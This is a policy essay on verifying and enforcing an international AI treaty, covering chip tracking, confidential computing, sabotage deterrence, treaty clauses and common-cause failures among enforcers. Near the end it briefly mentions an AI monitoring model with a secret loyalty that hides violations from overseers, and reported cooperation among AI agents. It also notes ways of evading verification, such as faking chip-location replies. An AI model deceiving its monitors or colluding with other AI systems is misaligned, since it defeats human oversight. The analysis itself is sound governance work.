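An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. A data centre with 100,000 of them would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and would be hard to conceal. One with 3,500 would draw about five megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public sources as supplements, because a state could build underground or underwater. But hiding a site takes specialised contractors and extra workers, any of whom might talk.

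*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly train one model across many small sites, while only a few firms make the chips. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and use cameras to check that they stay where their owners declared them.

Future chips might also prove where they are by answering signals from servers in known locations. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could use another machine to fake the reply.

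Plan A centres on chip tracking. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would move nearly all their chips to licensed "whitesites" and let each other's auditors inspect them. Auditors in the chip factories would make sure new chips went there too. The United States could then be confident about at least 98.5% of China's chips. The October 2025 estimate put China's stock at 231,000 H100 equivalents, so the other 1.5% would be about 3,500 H100s' worth. Running at full speed, those chips could reach the ISIA draft's training limit in three and a half days. Tracking this good would rule out a secret project on the scale of the largest companies, but a regime with a limit as low as the draft's would still need informants.

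### What needs access inside

States cannot reliably tell what a rival's chips are computing by watching from outside. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state acting alone can learn the "broad shape" of a rival's activities, such as its investment in chips and power supply, and can check whether the rival's declarations leave anything out. Spies and hackers may discover much more, but probably not the details of every computation in a rival's data centres, week after week.

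Harack and colleagues propose a way for rival states to check what a data centre's chips are used for while keeping the data secret. Equipment in the chips or on the network makes short digital fingerprints of the code and data the chips use. Later, the owner brings the code and data to a neutral data centre that the rival states have built and secured together. Computers there confirm that the fingerprints match and run the other side's tests, which can also stay secret. Only the result leaves the neutral data centre, for instance that a training run stayed within the limit.

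A neutral data centre could let each state check the results for itself, provided the institution did not run the centre alone. If it did, anyone who captured the institution could falsify every state's results at once. Harack and colleagues suggest using the chip features and the network devices in parallel, so that a flaw in one would not compromise both. States would also have to vet each other's equipment, because someone could hide antennas in it, as American technicians did in Iraq. If every state used the same AI model to interpret the results, a single fault in the model could lead them all to the wrong conclusion.

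None of this is ready for a treaty. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise checks might require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. The field is young enough that a recent draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, sets out assertions about the field's goals for experts to correct. Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology in the meantime. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) favours combining methods, because none is foolproof alone.

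Governments could begin work on independent monitoring without waiting for a treaty. In 2026 the American think tank IFP urged US intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally.

### Depending on the states' intelligence

The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It* makes its agency, the ISIA, depend on member states for intelligence. Article X requires each state to use its national technical means to check compliance and forbids it to hide things from those of other states. A division of the ISIA collects what the states choose to share. The drafters did not give the agency its own spies, which they say would be unprecedented. Baker and colleagues write that the IAEA, too, has often learned of violations from national agencies, and that an international agency allowed to spy would create new risks for the states it watched.

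This arrangement limits what a captured agency could do, because the source of a report would still have the information if the Director-General buried it. But it gives a lot of influence to the few states with good intelligence services. A great power could report its rivals' violations and keep quiet about its allies' or its own, and the agency would not know what it was missing. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so whoever supplies the tips could largely decide where those inspections take place.

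An agency with its own evidence is harder to steer. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea and found signs that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the United States supplied satellite pictures of suspected waste sites, the agency could compare them with its own results. It did the same with the forged Niger documents in 2003. But intelligence services commonly forbid recipients to share their information without permission, and the drafters mention this practice as a possible model. Under such a rule, council members might have to vote on an inspection after seeing only a summary. Letting a panel of experts from several countries see the original evidence would be a reasonable compromise.

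Information flows less freely from the agency back to the states. Inspectors would pass the Executive Council only what was pertinent to the treaty, and the Council would give "appropriate" information to a state with a complaint. A captured Council could decide that very little was appropriate. The test ban's rule would be safer because it gives every member both the readings and the secretariat's account of them.

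Whistle-blowers offer a way around this, because Article X lets them report to the ISIA or directly to a member state. An engineer at the agency who saw a colleague altering the logs could go to a foreign embassy. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented such reports, forbid retaliation, and offer asylum to whistle-blowers and their families. Its list of reportable violations covers hidden chips and secret data centres but does not expressly mention misconduct inside the agency. Complaints about retaliation would also go to the Executive Council, so an engineer who reported the Council would have to complain to the Council itself about any retaliation.

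Large projects have many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. They warn that these numbers could fall as AI takes over engineering work and that a violator could use a small group and watch it closely.

Informants can also lie, and the promise of asylum gives them a reason to. An Iraqi code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The Germans passed his claims to the United States but gave American officials almost no chance to question him. Colin Powell used the claims at the UN in February 2003, and Curveball later admitted that he had made them up. States that receive an informant's report should be able to question the informant themselves, or at least send someone they trust.

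### Letting everyone watch

AI 2040 Plan A proposes a more radical answer, called total research transparency. As the blog Planned Obsolescence explains, this means roughly that anyone in the world could see whatever a company's AI researchers can see and run any experiment they can run. Model weights and customers' data would stay secret. To protect the weights, Plan A would let only about one megabyte a second leave the research data centres and would publish a copy of everything that left. At that rate, a thief using the whole channel would need 23 days to steal a two-terabyte model.

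If members could check for themselves, a captured institution could not control what they knew. In AI Futures Project's imagined dispute over continual learning, companies and non-profits around the world quickly notice a Chinese breakthrough. They could similarly spot a forbidden training run or an attempt to give a model a secret loyalty.

Outside auditors see far less today. Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at the AI risk evaluator METR, describes preparing a report on whether AI companies might lose control of their systems. METR had to justify each question in advance. The companies' lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. A friend of the author compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

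But under Plan A, companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The METR evaluator accepts both points and expects a more limited regime that relies on auditors. That is probably realistic, but it brings back the question of who appoints the auditors. Supporters of openness reply that companies would have less reason to race for new methods if everyone could copy them immediately.

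Proliferation is a harder problem. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's launch post for the scenario, a reader worried that researchers might discover how to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. If they published the method, everyone would have it, and watching large data centres would no longer help. The reader proposed restricting advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances, punishing anyone who spread it, and stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones.

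A member of the project replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew the method, each could use it without the other knowing. The two governments would also be better placed than anyone else to run a secret project.

Plan A tries to reduce the danger by slowing the discovery of new methods and getting most progress from larger training runs. It still guesses that 67% of new methods would leak under total transparency, 47% if auditors filtered what came out, and 14% if researchers could not leave the site. It acknowledges that these guesses do not come from security experts. Plan A accepts the leaks because it considers bad regulation a greater threat than secret projects. Anyone who fears secret projects more should prefer closed research, but governments without auditors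 inside would then have to rely on what governments with auditors told them.

Monitoring AI can also turn into monitoring people. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information and centralise power, and they would confine it to large-scale computing. The ISIA draft goes further and suggests tracking the employment and whereabouts of former AI researchers. Someone who captured the institution could use those records to find people to recruit or silence. Plan A would expose researchers' work but leave most users alone. Nobody would record low-risk uses of older models, but the regime would log uses in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics.

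### States without satellites

Peru or Kenya could read public research logs as easily as the United States could, if they had the experts, but most other ways of checking favour rich countries. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could rely on the great powers to watch each other, because the United States and China would each want to catch the other cheating. This works only while they are rivals. Scher and colleagues propose a two-member council, and if Washington and Beijing used it to exempt their own companies, neither would have any reason to tell the rest of the world what it had seen.

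France tried to correct a similar imbalance in 1978, when it asked the UN to create an international satellite monitoring agency. UN experts reported in 1981 that this was technically feasible. The United States and the Soviet Union, which already had monitoring satellites, opposed the agency, and it was never created.

Small states can now buy satellite images from commercial suppliers. In 2021 researchers at an institute in California used such images to find about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in north-western China. They could not tell whether any silo would hold a missile, and an analyst who found a data centre this way could not tell what chips, if any, it held. States can share the cost of the images and the analysts' salaries. European countries have run a joint centre for satellite images near Madrid since the early 1990s.

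A few smaller countries have information that no satellite could provide. The Dutch company ASML makes all the world's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so the Netherlands can find out where each one goes. Almost any country could shelter a whistle-blower if it were willing to anger the government the whistle-blower had fled.

An AI treaty could help small states most by training their analysts and sending them the signed readings from every monitored data centre at the same time as the institution receives them. These states would still depend on sensors built by other countries, but anyone who captured the institution could not alter the readings they received. Host states would probably resist, because a rival could use detailed records of power use to tell when a large training run had begun. They might accept a delay of a few days, which would hide some of this information but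 leave small states a few days behind in a crisis.

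## What states may do alone, and what they may do against the institution

A state may have good evidence of a forbidden project but find nobody willing to act on it, because the institution has been captured and too few other members are ready to use their off-switches. The state can then protest, leave the treaty, or try to stop the project itself. Acting alone, which needs nobody's consent, is the last layer of redundant enforcement and the one most likely to start a war.

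### Deterrence by sabotage

MAIM, which relies on this last layer from the start, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a government whose rival is close to building superintelligence would rather disable the project than wait, because it fears for its survival whether or not the rival keeps control. The rival may gain weapons that overcome nuclear deterrence if it keeps control, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't.

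A state could probably stop another state's AI project. The largest data centres are easy to find, and no defence can currently protect them from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. A state that understood this would expect to lose its project and so would not attempt it.

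Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder. On the lowest rung, spies read the developers' messages and break into their phones. The next rung is covert sabotage, in which agents steal model weights, spoil training runs or make chips fail more often. The victim might blame bad luck, since training runs often go wrong anyway. The higher rungs are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical attacks on them, and finally strikes on many data centres at once or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

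These threats are meant to produce a stalemate like the one between nuclear powers, without a long treaty negotiation. States would still have to maintain it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other, and AI powers could similarly agree not to fortify their data centres. They could also tell each other which acts would lead to which responses, and allow inspections so that nobody attacked a site that only ran consumer services. Joint off-switches could eventually replace some of the sabotage. The stalemate need not last for decades, since its purpose is to give states time to develop better verification.

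### Would the threat work?

Critics' first objection to MAIM is that nobody would know when to attack, which is also a problem for Plan A. A country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* calls this a "salami slicing problem".

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that there is a line, which a state crosses when a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. But everyone notices a national blackout, whereas rivals could miss a laboratory handing its research over to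 AI a few tasks at a time. A treaty could supply a clearer line, such as a limit on training computation, but a captured agency might then change the limit.

Even a clear line is useless if states cannot see who has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the plan assumes. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis writes that the plan also assumes states can detect some level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. He thinks the final stage might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a state would have to attack on weaker evidence, well before the danger was obvious.

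Another objection concerns the punishment. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, pointed out in 2025 that a state that halts its project and a state whose project is sabotaged suffer much the same loss. Suppose that a racing state has a probability *s* of being stopped. If it succeeds, it gains *W* compared with giving up at the start, and if it fails, it loses *c*. It will race if

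(1 − *s*) × *W* > *s* × *c*.

When *c* is close to zero, any chance of success makes the race worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which makes *c* larger. But suppose the racer would waste $100 billion if stopped, and expects rivals to stop it nine times out of ten. The threat of being stopped then deters it only if it values success at less than $900 billion, and a government that expected military supremacy would probably value success at far more.

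The attacker also has reason to hesitate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States left open the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity.

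Hendrycks and Khoja think such complaints apply to any race to superintelligence, because frightened governments would consider sabotage with or without a theory about it. MAIM would at least have them begin with small, reversible attacks that left time to negotiate. That is a fair point about the fear, but a government that has publicly promised to escalate will find it harder to back down after a false alarm. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if all the important decision-makers already believe in it, and predicts that the arrangement will be temporary because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what states need to watch.

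In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the case for deterrence into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. Given that, he puts 60% on Chinese attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and given both, 60% on the United States backing down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but the plan depends on all three steps, so even at 80% for each it would work only about half the time.

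Some of the critics would rather make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment offers anyone total dominance. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while dispersing and hardening their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience. Resilience would protect lawful projects from mistaken or malicious attacks, but it would also protect a captured institution's project and so weaken the last layer of redundant enforcement.

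### A licence to act

*The Coalition* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty team, argues that threats won't deter some powerful people from pursuing superintelligence because they will find it too tempting, and that states must therefore be ready to defeat such projects, much as wartime allies defeat a common enemy.

Under Article XII of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It*, a member may take Protective Actions if there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to start. These may include hacking, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. They must be necessary and proportionate, and should be a last resort. Except in emergencies, a state must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians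 where practical, and it may not annex territory or use the action to overthrow a government.

The state must publish a statement when it acts, or as soon as security permits, giving the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it. The action must end once the ISIA certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, once inspectors verify that the dangerous hardware has been surrendered or destroyed, or once the acting state decides that the threat has passed. The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The ISIA's Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

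No article requires the acting state to ask permission, so even a captor who controlled every seat on the Council could not veto the first move. But the state also judges its own evidence. It has to name the targets in its statement but not explain how it knows about them, and the draft does not define "credible". A government that believed an informant like Curveball could meet every formal requirement and still destroy a harmless laboratory. The treaty could require the state to show its evidence to a few judges within days of acting, in secret if necessary.

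Cyprus shows how a state can use such a right to go beyond its stated purpose. When the island became independent in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed its constitutional order. If they could not agree on joint action, each reserved the right to act alone with "the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" created by the treaty. In July 1974 Greece's military rulers backed a coup on the island, and Turkey invoked this clause and invaded. The coup collapsed within days, but Turkey launched a second offensive in August and took more than a third of the island, where its troops remain. The ISIA draft does prohibit permanent occupation, but the prohibition alone would not force an army to leave.

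### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51, which preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". A state that defends itself must report to the Council immediately.

Training a model is not an armed attack, so a state that bombed a data centre would have to claim a right to act before any attack came, which lawyers have long argued about. The usual starting point is the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that such an act could be justified only by a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many governments accept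 self-defence against an imminent attack, while others read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and require the attack to have begun.

Far fewer accept force against a danger that is still taking shape. The United States claimed a right to use such force in its 2002 security strategy. A UN panel answered in 2004 that a state with good evidence of such a danger should take it to the Security Council. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, the Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

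The ISIA says that Article 51 may cover pre-emptive action, because a threat from superintelligence could be too large and too fast for anyone to wait. If that is right, a state that waited might never have another chance to defend itself. But Article XII stretches the idea of imminence, because it applies when someone is about to begin a forbidden *activity*, which might be years before that activity could hurt anybody. A government could make a similar case for acting against a rival's laser or vaccine research.

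The drafters' precedents include the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The strikes show that states sometimes use force in this way, but they do not establish that the law permits it. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, while Russia, China and many other governments said the strikes violated the Charter.

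A new treaty could not settle the matter by itself, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those of any other agreement. A state may lawfully consent to foreign force on its own territory, and the members' promise not to treat Protective Actions as aggression might count as consent in advance, but states that never joined have not consented. It is disputed whether a state can consent years beforehand, and whether it can withdraw that consent once an attack has been launched.

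The law also complicates MAIM, because Article 2(4) covers threats of force. In 1996 the International Court of Justice reasoned that if a use of force would be illegal, a declared readiness to use it is illegal too. A state that announced which AI projects it would bomb could therefore violate the UN Charter even if it never attacked. The lower steps on MAIM's escalation ladder are legally safer. International law has no general ban on spying, and a state injured by a treaty violation may respond with proportionate countermeasures that do not involve force. A cyberattack that wrecked a power plant would probably count as force, while one that covertly spoiled a training run might not.

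### When the agency judges the action

Suppose France discovers a forbidden training run in a country whose allies control the ISIA. French hackers shut down the data centre's cooling system, and France publishes the required statement. The next day the Director-General certifies that the run has ended. France must now stop interfering "without delay", even if its own satellites show that the site is drawing full power again.

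The Council then reviews the action and finds it unnecessary. It can call for sanctions on France, require it to accept extra monitoring and give up AI hardware, or even recommend that other members take Protective Actions against it. The treaty is designed to let states bypass a bad decision by the agency, but it also lets the agency punish them for doing so. France could ignore the ruling, and the drafters concede that no treaty can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. But smaller states would hesitate to ignore a ruling, and some would decide not to act in the first place.

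Whoever captures the institution could also turn the process against a rival. The agency would announce that the rival is building superintelligence and recommend action, which would give willing states the "credible evidence" they need. The rival's allies have already promised not to retaliate against measured actions, and the Council decides which actions were measured. Even an honest agency's finding can look like a signal to attack. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its inspection obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Israel had been preparing for months, but Iranian officials accused the agency of paving the way for the attack.

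Article XII could apply to the ISIA itself if the ISIA is training the forbidden model, because the article covers a "State or other actor (whether a Party or a non-Party)" and the ordinary meaning of "actor" includes an international organisation. The captors would answer that the treaty's bans bind states, so the ISIA cannot violate them. They could add that the presumption against large training runs does not apply to work the ISIA has authorised, and that it has authorised this run.

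The host state's treaty obligations give other members a way to act against a superintelligence project at an ISIA laboratory. Article I obliges every member to prevent the development of superintelligence on its territory, and the laboratory must stand on some state's territory. If the host lets the project continue, it violates the treaty, and other members may act against the facility on that basis. This reading seems sound, but members should not have to argue about it in an emergency. Adding a sentence to the treaty that says "actor" includes the ISIA and its staff would settle the question.

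The agency should also not judge cases against itself. A treaty could provide that the agency's certificates do not count in these cases, and that a court or a panel of states drawn by lot conducts the review instead. Otherwise, whoever had captured the agency could end a lawful action against themselves by certifying that their abuse had stopped.

Using force against the institution would also mean using force against its host country. A missile strike on the agency's data centre in Canada, for example, would be an attack on Canadian territory and might kill engineers from thirty countries. If Canada agreed that the agency was out of control, its police could enter the site or the power company could disconnect it. The agreement between the agency and its host is therefore a better place for this safeguard than an article about military action. The agreement could require the host to cut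 the power when a set share of members demanded it, and permit those members to disable the site if the host refused. Pressure might make a small host comply, but a nuclear-armed host could refuse, leaving the other members to rely on threats of sabotage, as under MAIM.

### Leaving the treaty

Members have often restrained international bodies by leaving and withdrawing their funding. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of 1984, complaining of political bias and bad management, and Britain followed a year later. The American departure alone cut UNESCO's budget by about a quarter. UNESCO reformed its management, and Britain returned in 1997 and the United States in 2003. Governments can misuse withdrawal like any other form of pressure, but they need no vote to use it, and it works even when a body's leaders ignore complaints.

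The ISIA draft nearly removes the right to withdraw. A member may leave only if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in danger, a condition borrowed from arms control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must move every monitored cluster of AI chips (any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s) abroad, under control that the ISIA approves, or make the chips permanently unusable. The same applies to advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

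The drafters have in mind North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and did not disarm under the sanctions that followed. If one country could leave the AI treaty with its chips and start racing to develop AI, others might follow. Countries outside the treaty would also face pressure. Writing on LessWrong about a closely related draft, MIRI's treaty team proposes denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, banning imports of their AI services, and giving members access to shared computers as a reason to stay.

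These rules work badly if the danger is the agency rather than the departing state. A state that left because someone had captured the ISIA would have to send its chips to a place the captors approved or destroy them, though destroying them would at least keep them from the captors. The state would then have no large computers and no vote, and its enemies on the Council could still recommend action against it. General treaty law would give the state only limited help, because it lets states suspend a treaty when another party seriously breaches it, and the agency is not a party.

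The treaty could give groups of states a safer exit. If a third of the members, for example, declared that the agency had been captured, they could transfer their chips and inspectors to a successor body that applied the same limits. The ban on superintelligence would bind them throughout, and only the body enforcing it would change. A partial precedent is the WTO, which took over from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1995. The drafters cite this as an example of one treaty superseding another, and for a year countries could belong to both. A captor's allies might use such a clause to break up an honest agency, but they would gain little as long as the successor was bound by the same limits and open to the same outside monitoring.

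### A trigger that gets past a veto

A state may also be able to act alone without hacking or bombing, if the treaty lets it trigger penalties itself. The best example is the "snapback" of sanctions in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions.

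Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore reversed the vote. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was in "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution *continuing* sanctions relief, and if it didn't, the old sanctions returned automatically. A veto could only block the continuation, so Britain, France and the United States could each make sure that the sanctions came back. The complaining state could act on its own belief that Iran had broken the deal, without a finding from the IAEA, so capturing the inspectors would not have kept the sanctions from returning.

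The first attempt to use it failed. The United States had left the deal in May 2018, but in August 2020 it claimed it still counted as a participant under the resolution and sent a notification. Thirteen of the Council's other 14 members objected, and the Council took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored that September, and almost every other government ignored the declaration. An AI treaty with a similar trigger would have to specify whether a member that had withdrawn, or was itself breaking the rules, could still use it.

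Britain, France and Germany sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits, and after the air strikes in June it had restricted the IAEA's access. The three governments offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. No agreement followed. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got four of the nine votes it needed, with nine against and two abstentions, so no veto was needed to block it. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same vote. The sanctions returned on the night of 27–28 September.

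The three governments triggered the snapback when they did partly because it was due to expire on 18 October. An expiry date is a common safeguard against the abuse of a power, but this one gave them a reason to use the power before they lost it.

Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the Europeans had themselves broken the deal and skipped its dispute procedure. Russia's ambassador to the UN said that the Council's members would be living in parallel realities, since the snapback had happened for some and not for others. The European Union restored its own sanctions within days. On 18 October Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council's role in the matter had ended, and they opposed reviving the committee that had overseen the sanctions. In November the IAEA's board demanded that Iran account for its uranium, and Iran cancelled an inspection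 agreement it had made in September. At the end of 2025 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed enrichment plants.

The trigger worked as its designers intended, letting one side restore the sanctions over the objections of two permanent members. But it could not make those members apply the sanctions, and it did not bring the inspectors back.

Thirty days would be too long for AI. A faster version could suspend a project as soon as a member complained and require a vote to restart it, with a limit on how often each member could complain. If the complaint also stopped the renewal of the chips' permits, the project would halt whether or not its government recognised the complaint. Russia and China could ignore the UN's sanctions on Iran because each country has to enforce them itself, but a government could not keep using chips without permits unless its engineers could break the lock.

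## When duplicate enforcers fail together

Engineers who learned to break the permit lock on one AI chip could probably break it on every chip of the same design. Even if the institution and a hundred governments each held a key to that lock, all the keys would become useless at the same time. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one event or influence disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. The value of redundant enforcement depends largely on how often such failures would occur.

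### The case for spare parts

Administrative reformers have often treated duplication as waste. Landau, a political scientist at the City University of New York, defended it in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He described an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau credited the reliability of airliners to this redundancy and thought organisations needed it too. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes a passage saying that "error could not be detected" in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". A lone AI agency would have this weakness, because nobody else could check its findings.

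The arithmetic also seems to favour duplication. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, who imagined a car with two braking circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in 100, and a third circuit cuts the risk of having no brakes to one in 1,000. These figures hold only if a fault in one circuit never affects the others.

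The designers of the DC-10 airliner made a similar assumption about its three hydraulic systems, each of which had its own pumps and fluid. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and flying metal cut all three. The pilots could steer only by varying the thrust of the other two engines, and 112 people died after the crash landing.

Failures of duplicate parts are rarely independent, according to Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, partly because the parts may have to bear the same loads. A spare part still generally makes the system safer, and engineers have a simple way to estimate by how much, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes. Suppose each of two enforcers fails to halt a dangerous project with probability *p*, and a share β of those failures has a cause that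 stops both enforcers. Then

P(both fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

Here β*p* is the chance that the shared cause strikes, and the squared term is the chance that both enforcers fail for separate reasons. If *p* is 0.1 and the failures are independent, β is zero and both enforcers fail 1% of the time. If a fifth of the failures share a cause, the sum is 0.02 + 0.08², or 2.64%. With more enforcers, their number replaces the exponent 2. (All these inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often governments would fail to stop an AI project.)

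| Number of enforcers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% |

Adding enforcers cannot bring the last column below 2%. But if the regime kept two enforcers and halved β to 0.1, they would fail together 1.81% of the time. A treaty designer with money for one improvement should therefore probably separate the existing enforcers rather than add another.

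Shared causes of error hurt large voting groups even more. In the earlier example, where a halt needs six votes from 20 members, a group whose members judge independently would miss about four real dangers in 100,000 and stop about three harmless projects in 10,000. If a fifth of each member's mistakes came from a source that misled everyone, the group would miss about six real dangers in 100 and stop about one harmless project in 100.

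Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem since at least 1975. American regulators published the first guideline on modelling it that year, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. O'Connor's *The Danger of Common Cause Failure* cites estimates that common causes may account for 20% to 80% of the unavailability of reactors' safety systems. In the two-enforcer example, the shared cause produces about three-quarters of the joint failures, which is within that range.

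A reactor's pumps fail by accident, but the enforcers would face someone trying to defeat them. Bunn's (2004) paper on nuclear security, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that guards face intelligent people who may think of an attack the designers did not. A captor would look for whatever the enforcers had in common and attack that first, so any β estimated from accidents would be too low.

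### What the enforcers would share

A treaty may list the institution and its member states as separate enforcers even when one great power influences most of them. Before the Iraq war, the United States influenced both UNSCOM and the OPCW, though the IAEA resisted. Allies could be easier to influence than inspectors, because many depend on the United States for troops and chips. If the enforcers were the institution, the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, all five might act as one if Washington wanted to protect a project.

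Having few chip suppliers makes compute easier to govern, but it also makes a shared fault more likely. O'Connor's example of a common cause is Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, which lost oil from all three engines on its way from Miami to the Bahamas because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. The crew restarted one engine and landed. A contractor who installed a faulty update on the world's off-switches could similarly disable all of them by accident.

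The devices that hold the signing keys need equal care. If an AI regime's keyholders all bought theirs from one firm, the firm's owner might be able to sign for all of them. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. The company rigged many of the machines so that its owners could read messages the customers thought were private.

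Several governments can also share a mistake when they rely on the same intelligence. The Iraqi informant Curveball invented weapons laboratories, and German intelligence passed his claims to both Washington and London, so the agreement between American and British analysts added little evidence. If intelligence services hid their sources, a council might count five reports as confirmation without knowing that they all came from one informant.

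AI monitoring tools could become the most widely shared cause of failure. Few countries have a company that trains the most advanced models, so Brazil, Kenya and the institution itself might all rent a model from the same American company to sort their monitoring data. They might even use it to investigate that company. If someone had given the model a secret loyalty, it could hide the same violation from all of them.

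Buying models from different companies would help, though perhaps less than hoped. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities separately write 27 versions of the same missile-defence program. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. AI companies train on much of the same text, so their models may also share blind spots. Separate AI systems might even cooperate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) describes cooperation among OpenAI agents that METR and Redwood Research investigated in August 2026.

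### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less safe. He gave three reasons, all of which apply to an AI regime.

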